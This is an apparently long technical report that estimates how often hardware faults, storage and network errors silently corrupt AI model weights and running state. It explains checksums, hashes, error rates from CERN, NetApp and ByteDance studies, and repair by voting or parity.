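When AEGIS confirms an incident, engineers return to an earlier checkpoint, which removes the damage only if that checkpoint was saved before the first error. Repeated errors on one of ByteDance's GPUs could be seconds or days apart. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a fault visibly changes the loss in only one step out of 10,000, the job will save at least ten corrupted checkpoints before anyone notices the problem.

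### How often the damage lasts

A corrupted training step almost always leaves some difference in the weights. To compare different kinds of error, Altenbernd and colleagues trained their smallest model, with 60 million weights, and flipped one chosen bit during one in ten of 1,000 training steps. In every run, the final weights differed from those of a run without errors, even where the loss was the same. One changed weight affects the next gradients of many others, so the difference spreads.

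U, the number of changed bits per copy, is a poor measure of corruption in training. After enough steps, corruption could leave a large share of the weights slightly different from what they would have been. But healthy hardware also produces different weights from run to run if the additions happen in a different order, so a difference alone does not mean the model is worse. It is more useful to count the incidents per training run and how many of them reduce the model's quality.

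Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, estimated how often corruption during training reduces a model's quality. They trained two small language models, with 124 million and 355 million weights, from scratch in a total of 7,664 runs. In each run, one of the 16 GPUs had a simulated permanent defect, with error patterns taken from circuit simulations of NVIDIA's H100. The team varied the defect's chance of causing an error in each step.

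Depending on the model and number format, 57 to 76 per cent of runs ended with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, within 1 per cent of its normal value. The rest either crashed, which is expensive but leaves no corrupted model, or finished with perplexity outside that range. In the smaller model with bfloat16 numbers, 27 per cent crashed and 6 per cent finished with changed perplexity. With an 8-bit format, 42 per cent crashed and only 0.5 per cent finished with changed perplexity.

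The frequency of errors made the largest difference. Defects that acted in up to one step in 100 had no measurable effect on perplexity, while those that acted in at least one step in 20 did. At ByteDance, the rarest errors occurred in one replay in 100 million, far below the rate that affected perplexity, but the worst GPUs failed in every replay. Errors that began earlier in training also did more damage.

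Harm to a model may not show up in its perplexity. Some of the 355-million-weight models had nearly normal perplexity but scored lower on two language tests, one about children's books and one about what pronouns refer to. These tests covered only a few types of faulty run, so they don't show how often this happens.

Results from real faulty hardware are similar but less precise. Ma and colleagues trained the same model on a faulty server and a healthy one in parallel and compared the results. Three of the 15 faulty servers made no errors in this test. On the others, the share of wrong numbers in the main calculations ranged from less than one in 100 trillion to about 3 per cent. During training from scratch, the loss stayed close to the healthy server's, but the weights drifted away from the healthy server's. When the team adapted an existing model, most servers produced models of similar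 quality, but on some the loss jumped, and a few of these jumps ruined the weights completely.

AEGIS's rate implies about 11 incidents in a job as large as the 54 days of Llama 3 training. If only visible failures raised an alarm, and one incident in six was visible, as at ByteDance, about nine would go unnoticed and could leave changes in the finished weights. AEGIS is known to have missed one faulty GPU in 35 million GPU-hours, which suggests fewer than one unnoticed fault per job of that size when it is running. It is uncertain whether nine unnoticed incidents would make a large model measurably worse. Tyagi and colleagues' results suggest that most would not, but their models had several thousand times fewer weights than Meta's two-trillion-weight model.

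## How often do stored and copied files change, and how much do checksums catch?

Stored files change more often than the specifications of disks and memory suggest. When CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, checked 33,700 files on its servers in 2007, it found damage in 22 of them. A cryptographic hash, a long fingerprint computed from a whole file, would catch practically all such damage, but only if software computes the hash before the damage happens and checks it after the last copy.

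### The path of a weight file

When a server loads a model, a drive reads the weight file and sends it to a storage controller, which puts the data in the server's memory. If the accelerator is in another server, a network adapter cuts the file into packets of about 1,500 bytes, and switches forward them. The data then cross an internal connection called PCI Express from the second server's memory to the accelerator's memory.

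Hardware checks the data at nearly every stage, but most checks cover only that stage.

| Stage | Usual check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Error-correcting code in each sector | Data that the drive put in the wrong place or never wrote |
| Storage system | Checksum for each block, on some systems | Damage from before the system computed the checksum |
| Server memory | ECC | Data that were already wrong on arrival |
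| Each network link | 32-bit CRC | Damage inside switches and adapters |
| Whole network connection | 16-bit TCP checksum | About one randomly damaged packet in 65,000 |
| PCI Express | CRC on each transfer | Damage before or after the transfer |
| Accelerator memory | ECC | Data that were already wrong on arrival |

Standards and specifications allow one wrong bit in 10¹⁰ for a network link, one in 10¹⁴ for a desktop disk and one in 10¹⁵ for a more expensive disk, according to *Silent Corruptions*, a talk about CERN's tests (Kelemen, 2007). At these rates, sending the reference model's 8 × 10¹² bits over one link would produce 800 wrong bits, nearly all of which the link's CRC would catch. Reading the model from a disk would produce one wrong bit in every 12 to 125 reads, depending on the disk. Much of the damage that engineers have found in practice came from other sources, especially firmware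 bugs and failing adapters.

### How a CRC and a hash work

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is the remainder from a kind of long division. The sender treats the data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed shorter number and attaches the remainder to the data. The division uses XOR instead of subtraction, so two equal digits give 0, two different digits give 1, and nothing carries between columns.

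Suppose the data are 1101 and the divisor is 1011, which leaves a three-bit remainder. The sender adds three zeros to the data, lines up the divisor with the leftmost 1, applies XOR, and repeats:

- 1101000 XOR 1011000 = 0110000
- 0110000 XOR 0101100 = 0011100
- 0011100 XOR 0010110 = 0001010
- 0001010 XOR 0001011 = 0000001

The remainder is 001, so the sender transmits 1101001. The receiver divides the whole string by 1011 and gets a remainder of zero if nothing has changed. If the third bit flips on the way, the string becomes 1111001 and the remainder is 110, which reveals the error.

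With XOR arithmetic, the receiver's remainder depends only on which bits flipped, not on the data. Damage therefore passes the check only if the pattern of flipped bits is a multiple of the divisor. Ethernet, the standard technology for local networks, uses a 33-bit divisor and a 32-bit remainder. A pattern that fits within 32 consecutive bits is too short to be a multiple, so the CRC always catches it. Among longer random patterns, about one in 4.3 billion (2³²) gets through. The same odds apply if an unrelated file replaces the original.

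SHA-256, the most common cryptographic hash, reads a file in blocks of 64 bytes and keeps a running state of 256 bits. It mixes each block into the state with 64 rounds of additions, bit rotations and logical operations. The final state is the hash. Changing one bit anywhere in the file changes about half of the hash's bits, and the chance that an unrelated file has the same hash is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

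Hashes also protect against tampering. Anyone can alter a file and adjust four bytes to keep the CRC the same, but nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. For accidental damage, a CRC is usually enough and takes less computation. If one file in 1,500 is corrupt, as at CERN, a 32-bit CRC would miss the corruption in about one file in six trillion.

### Corruption on disks

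CERN's engineers wrote a known pattern to a 2-gigabyte file, read it back and checked it against the original pattern. They repeated this every two hours on more than 3,000 machines for five weeks and found 500 errors on 100 machines, according to StorageMojo's *CERN's data corruption research* (2007), which summarises the laboratory's paper. At that rate the machines would have written about 2.5 petabytes, or about 5 terabytes for each error.

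In 80 per cent of the errors, a whole 64-kilobyte region was wrong. The engineers traced these to a bug in one manufacturer's disk firmware, the software built into the drive. The bug appeared when the drives were used with a certain controller card, and the engineers fixed it by updating 3,000 drives. Only 10 per cent of the errors were single flipped bits.

Kelemen's April 2007 talk reports a larger count for the same kind of test, about 1,000 incidents in 41 petabytes of traffic, on some 170 of 3,500 machines. Some damaged regions contained old data from an earlier test or another part of the disk, and others contained only zeros. Flipped bits usually came from bad memory, even in machines with ECC. Double flips outnumbered single flips three to one, perhaps because ECC had already repaired most of the single ones.

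*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (Borrill, 2026) combines the 500 errors with a total of 97 petabytes. Its only reference for this is StorageMojo's summary, which reports the 500 errors for the five-week test and doesn't mention 97 petabytes. Dividing 500 errors by 97 petabytes would make the error rate look about 40 times lower than it was in that test.

The 22 damaged files, one in 1,500, came from a separate check of 8.7 terabytes of users' data. CERN put the overall error rate at about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per byte. If those errors had been spread evenly, an average file of 260 megabytes would have had about 77 wrong bytes, and almost no file would have been intact.

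*An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2008) was a much larger study. It used 41 months of logs, starting in January 2004, from 1.53 million disk drives in storage systems made by Network Appliance, now called NetApp. The systems stored 64 extra bytes with every 4-kilobyte block, including a checksum and a record of which file the block belonged to. The systems recomputed the checksum whenever they read a block, and about once every two weeks they also read through whole groups of disks to look for errors.

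The systems found about 400,000 blocks that didn't match their checksums, none of which the drives had reported as errors. These blocks were on 3,855 drives, or one drive in 400. Among the cheaper drives, 0.86 per cent had at least one mismatch, compared with 0.065 per cent of the more expensive ones. Errors that the drives did report were much more common. Each year, an average of 9.5 per cent of the cheaper drives had sectors they couldn't read, while about 0.5 per cent had silent mismatches.

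As with memory, errors were concentrated in a few devices, with the worst 1 per cent of the affected drives accounting for over half of the mismatches. Half of the affected drives had three mismatches or fewer, but one had 33,000. One storage system had 92 affected drives, which suggests that they shared a faulty part, such as an adapter. In one drive model, the same block numbers failed on many drives in unrelated systems, probably because of a hardware or firmware bug. Copies of a file stored in those blocks could all be damaged in the same place.

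Block checksums missed one kind of error, in which a drive reports that it has written a block but never does. The old data stay on the disk with their old checksum, and the two still match. Checking the record of which file each block belonged to revealed such errors on 365 drives, about a tenth as many as had checksum mismatches. If a developer replaced a weight file with a newer version and one write went missing, the file could contain a block of old weights that passed its checksum. A separately stored hash of the whole file would catch the mistake.

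The mismatch rate is the rate before repair, and the systems could usually rebuild a damaged block from extra data on other drives. But 8 per cent of the mismatches were found only while a system was already rebuilding a failed drive, when there might not have been enough spare data left to repair them. The CERN and NetApp studies both describe magnetic disks from the 2000s. Servers today often load weights from flash drives, so the rates may not carry over, although flash drives also depend on complicated firmware.

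### Corruption in transit

A network device normally discards a packet with a bad CRC, and the sender transmits it again. Zhuo, Ghobadi and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and Mitigating Packet Corruption in Data Center Networks*, studied such losses on 350,000 links in 15 data centres. Corruption affected fewer links than congestion did, but the affected links lost a larger share of their packets, and each link's corruption rate stayed about the same over time. These errors slow down the copying of a weight file but don't change its contents.

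Ethernet's CRC protects a packet only until the next switch. *Ethernet Checksums Are Not Good Enough for Storage* (2015) explains that a switch that routes packets between networks has to change some address fields, so it computes a new CRC. If faulty memory inside the switch damages the packet before the new CRC is computed, that CRC will match the damaged data.

TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, therefore adds its own checksum, which the final receiver checks. The checksum is a sum of the data in 16-bit pieces, so it stays the same if two pieces swap places or if two errors cancel out. It has only about 65,000 possible values, so about one randomly damaged packet in 65,000 passes the check.

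*Когда CRC и TCP чексуммы спорят* (MoiseevVI, 2014) quotes an experiment that comes close to that prediction. The experiment involved sending about 10 terabytes of random data to a receiver that sometimes joined fragments of different packets by mistake. UDP, a simpler protocol with the same type of checksum, detected 8,847,668 errors, and 121 corrupted pieces of data got through, compared with about 135 expected by chance.

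Real damage to packets isn't random, so Jonathan Stone and Craig Partridge studied damaged packets from working networks. They concluded in a 2000 paper that the TCP checksum would miss errors in roughly one packet in 16 million to one in 10 billion. A one-terabyte copy of the reference model fills about 700 million packets, so it would arrive with about 40 undetected damaged packets at the higher rate, while at the lower rate about one copy in 15 would have any.

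Senders retransmit rejected packets, so Stone could compare each damaged packet with a good copy. In the mailing-list discussion *Really End-to-end or CRC vs everything else?*, he reports that the most common error pattern was one flipped bit, but the average damaged packet differed from the good copy in thousands of bits. Networks, like disks, tend to corrupt whole stretches of data.

Faulty network adapters were one cause of corruption. *What should e2e protocols know about lower layers?* (Stone, 2001) quotes Partridge's recollection that some machines corrupted about one packet in 100. The adapter damaged the data after the machine had computed the TCP checksum but before the adapter computed the CRC, so the CRC matched the damaged data and only the TCP checksum could reveal the problem.

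In 2015, a failing switch at Twitter corrupted packets, and some of the bad data ended up in a cache, a temporary store that many programs read from. The errors continued after engineers replaced the switch and stopped only when they cleared the cache. In *How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail*, Jones (2015) suspected that a few bad packets had passed both checksums by luck. He later reported in *Corrupt data over TCP* (2016) that the cause was a bug in the Linux operating system that skipped the TCP check. He adds that on most days no machine in Twitter's fleet received a packet with a bad TCP checksum, but that one hardware failure could corrupt a huge number of packets.

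AI clusters often move data between servers with a faster method called RDMA, which bypasses TCP. On Ethernet, RDMA adds a second 32-bit CRC that switches leave unchanged, so it covers the data all the way from the sending adapter to the receiving adapter. It can't detect damage that happens before the sending adapter computes the CRC or after the receiving adapter checks it.

Recent evidence from training clusters suggests that silent corruption in transit is rare. Lei and colleagues traced all of ByteDance's AEGIS incidents to faulty GPUs and none to the network. But AEGIS is designed to check calculations, not transfers, so this is weaker evidence about networks than about GPUs.

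### Checking from end to end

Engineers can cover the gaps between checks by adding one that spans the whole path, an approach called the end-to-end principle. The program that creates the data computes a checksum, and the program that finally uses the data recomputes it and compares the two. This can detect damage whether a drive, an adapter or a switch caused it. Google's *Silent Data Corruption*, a guide for cloud customers, gives the example of gRPC, a Google library for communication between programs, which adds software checksums to all messages. Google's network hardware already computes checksums, but a network processor could damage the data before the hardware check begins.

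A bug at NERSC, a US supercomputing centre, shows what can happen without such a check. NERSC (2024) told users that a faulty network driver might have corrupted files on their way to or from storage since July 2022. Some of the storage systems had end-to-end checksums, but these didn't cover the network connection to the computing nodes. If a file was damaged before it reached storage, the storage system would compute a checksum that matched the damaged file.

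In November 2023, NERSC turned on network checksums for Perlmutter's main working storage. Over the next five months, the checksums caught two corrupted transfers, and the system repeated both transfers. NERSC didn't say how much data had moved, so we can't calculate an error rate per bit. The count also reflects a software bug, not just hardware faults. The checksums made large transfers about 17 per cent slower, which helps explain why operators sometimes leave them off.

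End-to-end checking can't detect errors made before the first checksum is computed. Suppose a developer converts finished weights to an 8-bit format on a server with a defective core. The core gets some of the numbers wrong, and the server writes them to a file and computes the file's hash. Every later copy will match that hash even though it contains the wrong numbers. Facebook's missing files were a similar case, because a hash of the output database would have matched even though files were missing from it.

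The usual remedy is to use a second machine as a check. Google recommends keeping copies of important data on different machines, computing their checksums separately and comparing them. It also suggests encrypting data on one processor, decrypting it on another and checking that the result matches the original. For weights, two servers could convert the same original file and compare hashes of the results, because two defective processors would rarely make the same mistake. The comparison works only if healthy machines give identical results, as with replaying a training job.

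A defective core can miscalculate a hash too, but that usually does little harm. If the stored hash is wrong, good copies fail the check until someone recomputes the hash on another machine. If the core makes a mistake while checking a copy, the operator replaces a good copy with a new one.

### What common formats and tools check

Some software that handles model weights leaves error checking to other programs. Safetensors, a popular format for published weights, consists of a short header that lists each array's type, shape and position, followed by the numbers. It has no checksum for the numbers. A program that loads the file can detect that part of it is missing, because the file's length won't match the header, but it won't detect a flipped bit in a weight.

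Download services can supply the missing hash. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, publishes a SHA-256 hash for large files, which users can compare with the hash of their own copy. Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, names each model file by its SHA-256 hash and checks the hash after downloading. Cloud services generally use shorter checksums. Google Cloud Storage keeps a 32-bit CRC with each stored file. Amazon's standard software for its S3 storage service has added a CRC to uploads by default since late 2024.

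These checks protect the upload or the download, but a server may later load the same file from its own drive many times without checking the hash again. One processor core can compute SHA-256 at roughly one to two gigabytes a second, so a terabyte takes about 10 to 15 minutes. Hashing parts of the file on many cores at once would take well under a minute. This check would cover the drive and the server's memory. To cover the copy to the accelerator too, the operator would have to compute the checksum from the weights in the accelerator's memory.

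Files can also change while nobody is using them, so Google recommends checking stored data periodically. Negru, Latchezar and colleagues describe a system that checks samples of the files from ALICE, a CERN experiment with about 200 petabytes of data, because reading all of them would take too much time and computing. Lien (2011), in *Integrity Checking and Monitoring of Files on the CASTOR Disk Servers*, reports that CERN's earlier procedure checked very few files a day to avoid slowing down normal work. A one-terabyte master copy is 200,000 times smaller than the ALICE archive, so its owner could easily check all of it every day.

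A checksum can reveal damage, but repairing it requires a second copy that still matches the checksum. Red Hat, a Linux vendor, suggests combining dm-integrity, a Linux feature that stores checksums for data on disk, with a mirrored drive that can supply a good copy of any damaged block. For a master copy of weights, a few verified copies on separate machines would serve the same purpose.

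## How often does a copy of a model's weights differ from the original?

If an operator verifies every weight file with a hash, about one in 5,000 copies of the reference model will pick up an unnoticed error during a month of use, almost always in the accelerators' memory. If nobody checks the file after copying it, the share is closer to one in 50, although that figure relies on disk measurements from 2007.

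Both figures count damaging events, such as a bad disk write or a faulty memory row, rather than changed bits, because one event can change a single bit or hundreds of thousands.

### Copying the file

CERN's tests are still the most useful data on unchecked copying, but their error rates differ. Kelemen counted about 1,000 incidents in 41 petabytes, or one per 41 terabytes. That is about 0.02 per copy of the one-terabyte reference model. The five-week test that StorageMojo summarises had about one error per 5 terabytes, or 0.2 per copy. The check of users' data found 22 damaged files in 8.7 terabytes, or 2.5 per terabyte, but those files had also crossed networks and spent time on disks.

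Dividing 97 petabytes by 500 errors gives a lower rate of one error per roughly 190 terabytes, or about 0.005 per copy. This is close to Drake's 0.0033 mutations per genome, but the match is partly a coincidence because the error count and the data volume come from different tests. CERN tested the 97 petabytes over six months and reported about 128 megabytes of corrupted data. If the damage came in 64-kilobyte pieces, that is about 2,000 events, or one per 50 terabytes, which again gives 0.02 per copy.

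A bigger problem with the comparison to microbes is that a typical mutation changes one base, whereas four-fifths of the errors in the five-week test affected a whole 64-kilobyte region. If unrelated data replaced such a region, about half of its 524,288 bits would change. At 0.02 events per copy, the average copy would have about 4,000 changed bits, over a million times Drake's figure, even though 98 copies in 100 would be perfect. Mutation rates also vary among microbes. *Rates of Mutations and Transcript Errors in the Foodborne Pathogen Salmonella enterica* reports about 0.0005 mutations per genome per generation, nearly seven times below Drake's rate, from 18 strains followed for a total of 1.36 million generations.

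The age of the data matters too. Without one firmware bug, the error rate in the five-week test would have been about five times lower. *Empirical Measurements of Disk Failure Rates and Error Rates* (Gray and van Ingen, 2005) describes another early experiment, which moved 2 petabytes through cheap hardware at Microsoft. At the advertised rate of one read error per 10 terabytes, there should have been 200 errors, but there were only five, each of which typically damaged several blocks. The drives reported these errors, so they were not silent. A reasonable middle estimate is 0.02 events per copy, but the true rate could be ten times lower or a hundred times higher.

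A 32-bit CRC misses about one damaged file in 4.3 billion, so it reduces an error rate of 0.02 per copy to about 5 × 10⁻¹² unnoticed errors per copy. A rate of 0.005 falls to about 10⁻¹². With SHA-256, the unnoticed rate is about 10⁻⁷⁹. The main remaining risk is that the software skips the check. If a bug caused that in one copy out of a million, the unnoticed rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 4,000 times the rate when the CRC always runs.

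CERN now requires a 32-bit checksum for every file in its tape archive. The tape drives compute the checksum themselves and read back each file as they write it.

### A year on disk

In the NetApp study, Bairavasundaram and colleagues found that an average of 0.466 per cent of the cheaper drives and 0.042 per cent of the more expensive ones developed silent mismatches each year. At these rates, a weight file that fills a whole drive would have about 0.005 damaging events per year on a cheaper drive and 0.0004 on a more expensive one. Larger drives were not clearly more likely to have mismatches, so a file that takes up a small part of a modern drive might face a lower risk.

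The rate of mismatches varied widely between drive models. Within 17 months, 3.5 per cent of the drives of one cheaper model had mismatches, compared with 0.27 per cent of another. Regular reads of the whole disk found 49 per cent of the mismatches on the cheaper drives and 73 per cent on the more expensive ones. Without those reads, much of the damage would have gone unnoticed until someone needed the data.

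Checking the file's hash when a server next reads it catches this damage as reliably as damage from copying.

### Loading

Loading a file without checking it is another unchecked copy, so CERN's 0.02 is a rough estimate for this stage too. *PipeBoost* (2025) describes a system for starting AI servers quickly. The server sends a different part of the file from main memory to each GPU, which converts that part into model parameters. The GPUs can start answering requests together while the remaining parts load.

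If the software checks the hash in main memory, only the transfer to the accelerators and the conversion remain unprotected by it. Suppose they take a minute and involve one server processor and 11 accelerators, enough to hold a terabyte at 96 gigabytes each. At the average rates estimated for Google's processors and ByteDance's GPUs, 820 and 500 FIT, the expected number of errors is

(820 + 11 × 500) × 10⁻⁹ per hour × 1/60 hour ≈ 10⁻⁷.

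Those rates are for computation errors in general, and copying data uses fewer arithmetic circuits. The estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 1,000.

### Thirty days in accelerator memory

The number of errors per month before correction is very uncertain. The DDR4 rate for transient faults would give 0.02 flips a month in the reference model, and 1 FIT per megabit would give six. Logged error rates in HBM are much higher. Ko and colleagues cite a study of 15,000 accelerators in which each HBM2 die averaged 35 errors a month, compared with 0.07 per DDR4 device in ByteDance's servers. If each die held one gigabyte, a terabyte would have 35,000 errors a month. Many of these are probably repeated errors from the same defects, and they appear more often because software reads HBM so heavily.

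Error-correcting memory repairs almost all memory errors. At the rate for the H100s on the Delta supercomputer, the reference model would have 0.085 uncorrectable errors in 30 days, so about one copy in 12 would need reloading. Those errors do not count as changes because the memory detects them.

Two methods give similar estimates for the errors that raise no alarm:

- ByteDance's AEGIS system found one silent memory fault in 35 million GPU-hours. Eleven accelerators running for 30 days use about 7,900 GPU-hours, so the expected number is about 2 × 10⁻⁴.
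- A single-bit-repair code on GPU memory would let through about 0.4 per cent of completely random damage. Applying that share to Delta's 0.085 gives about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

This close agreement is partly luck. The first estimate depends on a single case, and AEGIS could easily miss a changed weight. The second assumes that faults scramble a whole block at random. Either estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

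### The whole budget

| Stage | Damaging events before checks | Unnoticed events after checks | Main source of the inputs | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the file | 0.02 | 5 × 10⁻¹² with a 32-bit CRC, practically none with SHA-256 | Kelemen, 2007 | 10 times lower to 100 times higher |
| One year on a cheaper disk | 0.005 | 10⁻¹² with a 32-bit CRC | Bairavasundaram and colleagues, 2008 | About 10 times either way |
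| Loading | 0.02 | 10⁻⁷ if software checks the hash in main memory | CERN's copying rate; Google and ByteDance for computation errors | 100 times before checks, 1,000 times after |
| 30 days in accelerator memory | 0.02 to 35,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | DDR4 and HBM2 field data; ByteDance for silent faults | Six orders of magnitude before checks, one or two after |

Accelerator memory is the largest remaining source of differences, about 2,000 times larger than loading. Servers usually check the weights against a hash only before loading them, so the loaded copy goes unchecked. An operator could reduce these differences by hashing the weights in accelerator memory once a day and reloading any copy that fails the check. In a 30-day run, an error lasts 15 days on average without checks, but only about half a day with daily checks.

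The ranking changes if an operator checks the file after downloading it but skips the check when loading it from the server's own drive, as many tools allow. Loading then contributes about 0.02, or 100 times as much as memory. A changed weight often has little effect, but Ko and colleagues found that a single bit flip in a critical position significantly reduced the accuracy of a small language model.

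### When a few machines cause most errors

All the errors in CERN's five-week test occurred on 100 of more than 3,000 machines. Each machine wrote about 840 gigabytes, and those 100 averaged five errors each, or six per terabyte. Almost any one-terabyte copy made on one of them would be damaged, while copies made on the other machines would probably be fine, so about 3 per cent of copies would be damaged. Spreading the same 500 errors evenly across all the machines would damage 18 per cent of copies, though each damaged copy would have fewer errors.

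The difference was larger for NetApp's disks, which averaged 0.26 mismatches each over the study. If the mismatches had been independent, 23 per cent of disks would have had at least one. Only 0.25 per cent did, and those averaged 104 each.

Errors can be even more unevenly distributed across accelerators. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports 38,905 uncontained memory errors across 848 of Delta's GPUs, an average of 46 per GPU. Only four of those GPUs had any, and one of them produced 99 per cent of the total. These errors raised alarms, so they were not silent, but they show that a fleet average can be far from the rate on a typical GPU.

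The estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for accelerator memory already counts each faulty GPU as one event, so clustering doesn't reduce it. The time a faulty GPU stays in service matters more, because each new set of weights loaded onto it is exposed to the same defect. If operators took a year to remove each faulty GPU, it could damage 12 successive 30-day copies, and the share of damaged copies would rise from one in 5,000 to about one in 400. Even an error that raises alarms can continue if nobody is monitoring for it, as one uncontained memory error did for 17 days during testing on Delta.

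### How servers get their weights

Operators load weights whenever they start a server, add capacity or recover from a fault. Each reload overwrites the accelerator's memory and removes any bit flips that have built up. A reload can't repair a defective memory cell, which may go on to corrupt the new weights.

Some newer systems copy weights directly from accelerators that already hold them. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that stores the weights in one continuous block of memory instead of tens of thousands of separate pieces, which makes them faster to send. It can also pass them along a chain of servers. FlashBoot cut loading time from 20.1 seconds to 0.4 on one server, and from 87 seconds to 0.32 on a whole rack. At that speed, a server could reload its weights every hour and lose about 0.01 per cent of its time. But weights copied from another accelerator include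 any errors in that accelerator's memory.

Reinforcement learning reloads weights much more often, because the model changes while other servers use it to generate practice answers. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the training machines send about 260 gigabytes of new weights to six groups of servers after each step. Each update pauses text generation for 15 to 18 seconds. If each step took ten minutes, the weights would spend so little time in memory that the expected number of silent errors would fall from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to about 5 × 10⁻⁸. The system never resends one 95-gibibyte table, over a quarter of the model's data, so an error there could last until the server restarts.

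*Miles v0.1* (2026), a system for the same kind of training, normally broadcasts the new weights to all the servers. It can also write them directly from the training machines into the servers' memory, but this was up to 70 per cent slower when each side had only one machine. For Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion weights, the accelerators convert the weights to a smaller number format after every transfer. The conversion takes about 0.9 seconds, and the original file's hash can't be used to verify the result. At ByteDance's average error rate, 11 GPUs would make about one error per billion conversions, but a badly defective GPU could make an error in every conversion.

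In both systems, the training machines hold the master copy of the weights, which changes with every training step. Reloading removes errors from the servers, but an error in the master copy spreads to every server with the next update.

### Copying from copies

Let ε be the chance that one round of copying damages the weights. If each copy comes from the previous one, the chance that the nth copy is damaged is

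1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With unchecked files and ε = 0.02, the chance that a copy differs from the original is 18 per cent after ten successive copies and 87 per cent after a hundred. If every copy comes directly from an intact master, the chance for each stays at 2 per cent however many the operator makes. With a 32-bit CRC at every step, it would take over 100 billion successive copies for the chance to reach one half.

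Copies can also make further copies. If a model and all its copies each copy themselves once per round, there are 1,024 copies after ten rounds, including the original. The average copy is five steps from the original. The chance that a random copy is perfect is (1 − ε/2)¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, so about 98 copies would be damaged on average. Copying them all directly from the original would damage about 20.

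The damage would also be less varied than 98 separate accidents, because later copies inherit earlier errors. Half of the final population would inherit an error made in the first copy, while an error made in the last round would affect only one copy.

A checksum computed by the sending server detects damage during the transfer, but not errors that were already in the sender's copy. Comparing the new copy with the master's hash detects both. With that check, a long chain of copies is as safe as copying directly from the master, and the master doesn't have to send the file to every server.

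If copies aren't checked against the master's hash, errors in memory can pass from server to server. Suppose each server runs for 30 days before a new one copies its weights. At 2 × 10⁻⁴ silent errors per run, the chance that the latest copy is damaged would be about 0.24 per cent after a year and 2.4 per cent after ten years.

### Repairing damage by comparing copies

If two copies differ, at least one is wrong, but comparing them doesn't show which. With three copies, software can compare them piece by piece and keep the version of each piece that at least two copies share. Kelemen lists this kind of majority vote among the ways to correct corruption.

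Voting can recover the original even if every copy is damaged. Suppose three one-terabyte copies are each divided into about 15 million regions of 64 kilobytes, and each copy has ten damaged regions in random places. The vote can fail only if two copies are damaged in the same region. There are three pairs of copies and 10 × 10 ways to match the damaged regions in each pair, so the chance of this is about 3 × 100 ÷ 15 million, or one in 50,000.

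Storage systems get a similar result with less extra space by using parity, an XOR of the data on several drives. If three drives hold 1011, 0110 and 1100, the parity is 0001. If the second drive's data fail their checksum, the system can recover 0110 by XORing 1011, 1100 and 0001. The checksum is necessary because parity alone can't show which number is wrong. When the systems Bairavasundaram and colleagues studied found data that passed their checksums but did not match the parity, they treated the data as correct and computed new parity. If a drive had missed a write, this would make the old data permanent. Systems with two kinds of parity can tell whether the data or the parity is wrong.

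Hashing small pieces of the weights separately further reduces the work of repair. If an operator divides a terabyte into a million one-megabyte pieces and stores a 32-byte hash for each, the hashes take up only 32 megabytes. A server can then find a damaged piece and replace only that piece, using any copy in which the same piece matches the hash.

Voting works only if errors arise independently in each copy. They may not, since certain block numbers failed on many NetApp drives of the same model. Errors inherited from a common ancestor are a bigger risk. If half of the population inherited an error from the first copy, three copies chosen at random would vote for the damaged version about half the time.

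## How often is an AI's running state corrupted?

If serving a model produces silent hardware errors as often as training one does, roughly one in 20,000 instances will have such an error during an eight-hour task. Most of these errors are miscalculations, which error-correcting memory can't detect. Ordinary rounding on healthy hardware changes answers far more often.

### What an instance holds

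An instance's running state includes the text of its instructions, the messages and documents it has received, and everything it has written so far. The model handles this text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes numbers called keys and values, which it uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones. The server stores these numbers in the accelerators' memory, in the KV cache. Running state also includes any saved notes and, in systems that adjust the weights during use, the adjusted weights.

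The KV cache is much larger than the text it is computed from. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, give its size as about 2.25 mebibytes per 16 tokens for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. At that size, the cache for a 30,000-token context takes up 4.4 gigabytes, while the text would fit in about 120 kilobytes. The cache is then over a quarter of the size of the weights in a 16-bit format.

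Operators can check loaded weights against a master copy, but running state has no master copy, because each instance creates its own as it works. The server could recompute the KV cache from the text and compare the two versions. That would double the work of reading the text, and rounding can make two correct versions differ slightly, so a mismatch wouldn't prove an error. The model's output is harder to check because chat services usually pick each token partly at random, so a second run would normally produce different text.

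### Flipped in memory or wrong from the start

As with other stored data, ECC and checksums can catch a bit that flips after the server stores the KV cache, but not a number that the processor miscalculated before that.

vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, doesn't check its KV cache at all. Yamamoto and Matsuura added a SHA-256 hash for each shared block of the cache and flipped one bit in each of 120 trials. The hashes revealed every flip and gave no false alarms. They didn't measurably slow the model down, though the test machine was a workstation whose processor and GPU share memory. On most servers, each check would mean copying the block out of the accelerator first. The hash would also match a block that the GPU had miscalculated, because the software can only compute it after the GPU has finished the block.

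Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, compared checks on 16 sets of predictions from a neural network that had run on faulty GPUs. Integrity checks on the stored data flagged none of the 16, even when combined with a check that every probability lay between 0 and 1. Matrix checksums, like those ByteDance uses in training, flagged all 16 and raised no false alarms in eight runs on healthy hardware.

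Miscalculation also seems to be more common than memory corruption. Zheng and colleagues rule out ECC-protected memory as a source of the silent corruption they saw at ByteDance, while Lei and colleagues traced the problem to memory in one of the eight faulty machines they analysed there. *ReaLM* (2025), a study of errors that occur while language models run, tests only miscalculations, on the assumption that ECC handles memory errors.

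### One instance's exposure

ByteDance's AEGIS system found one incident of silent corruption per 1.9 million GPU-hours of training. The reference model needs at least 11 accelerators, so an eight-hour task uses 88 GPU-hours. The expected number of incidents is

88 ÷ 1.9 million ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 22,000 tasks.

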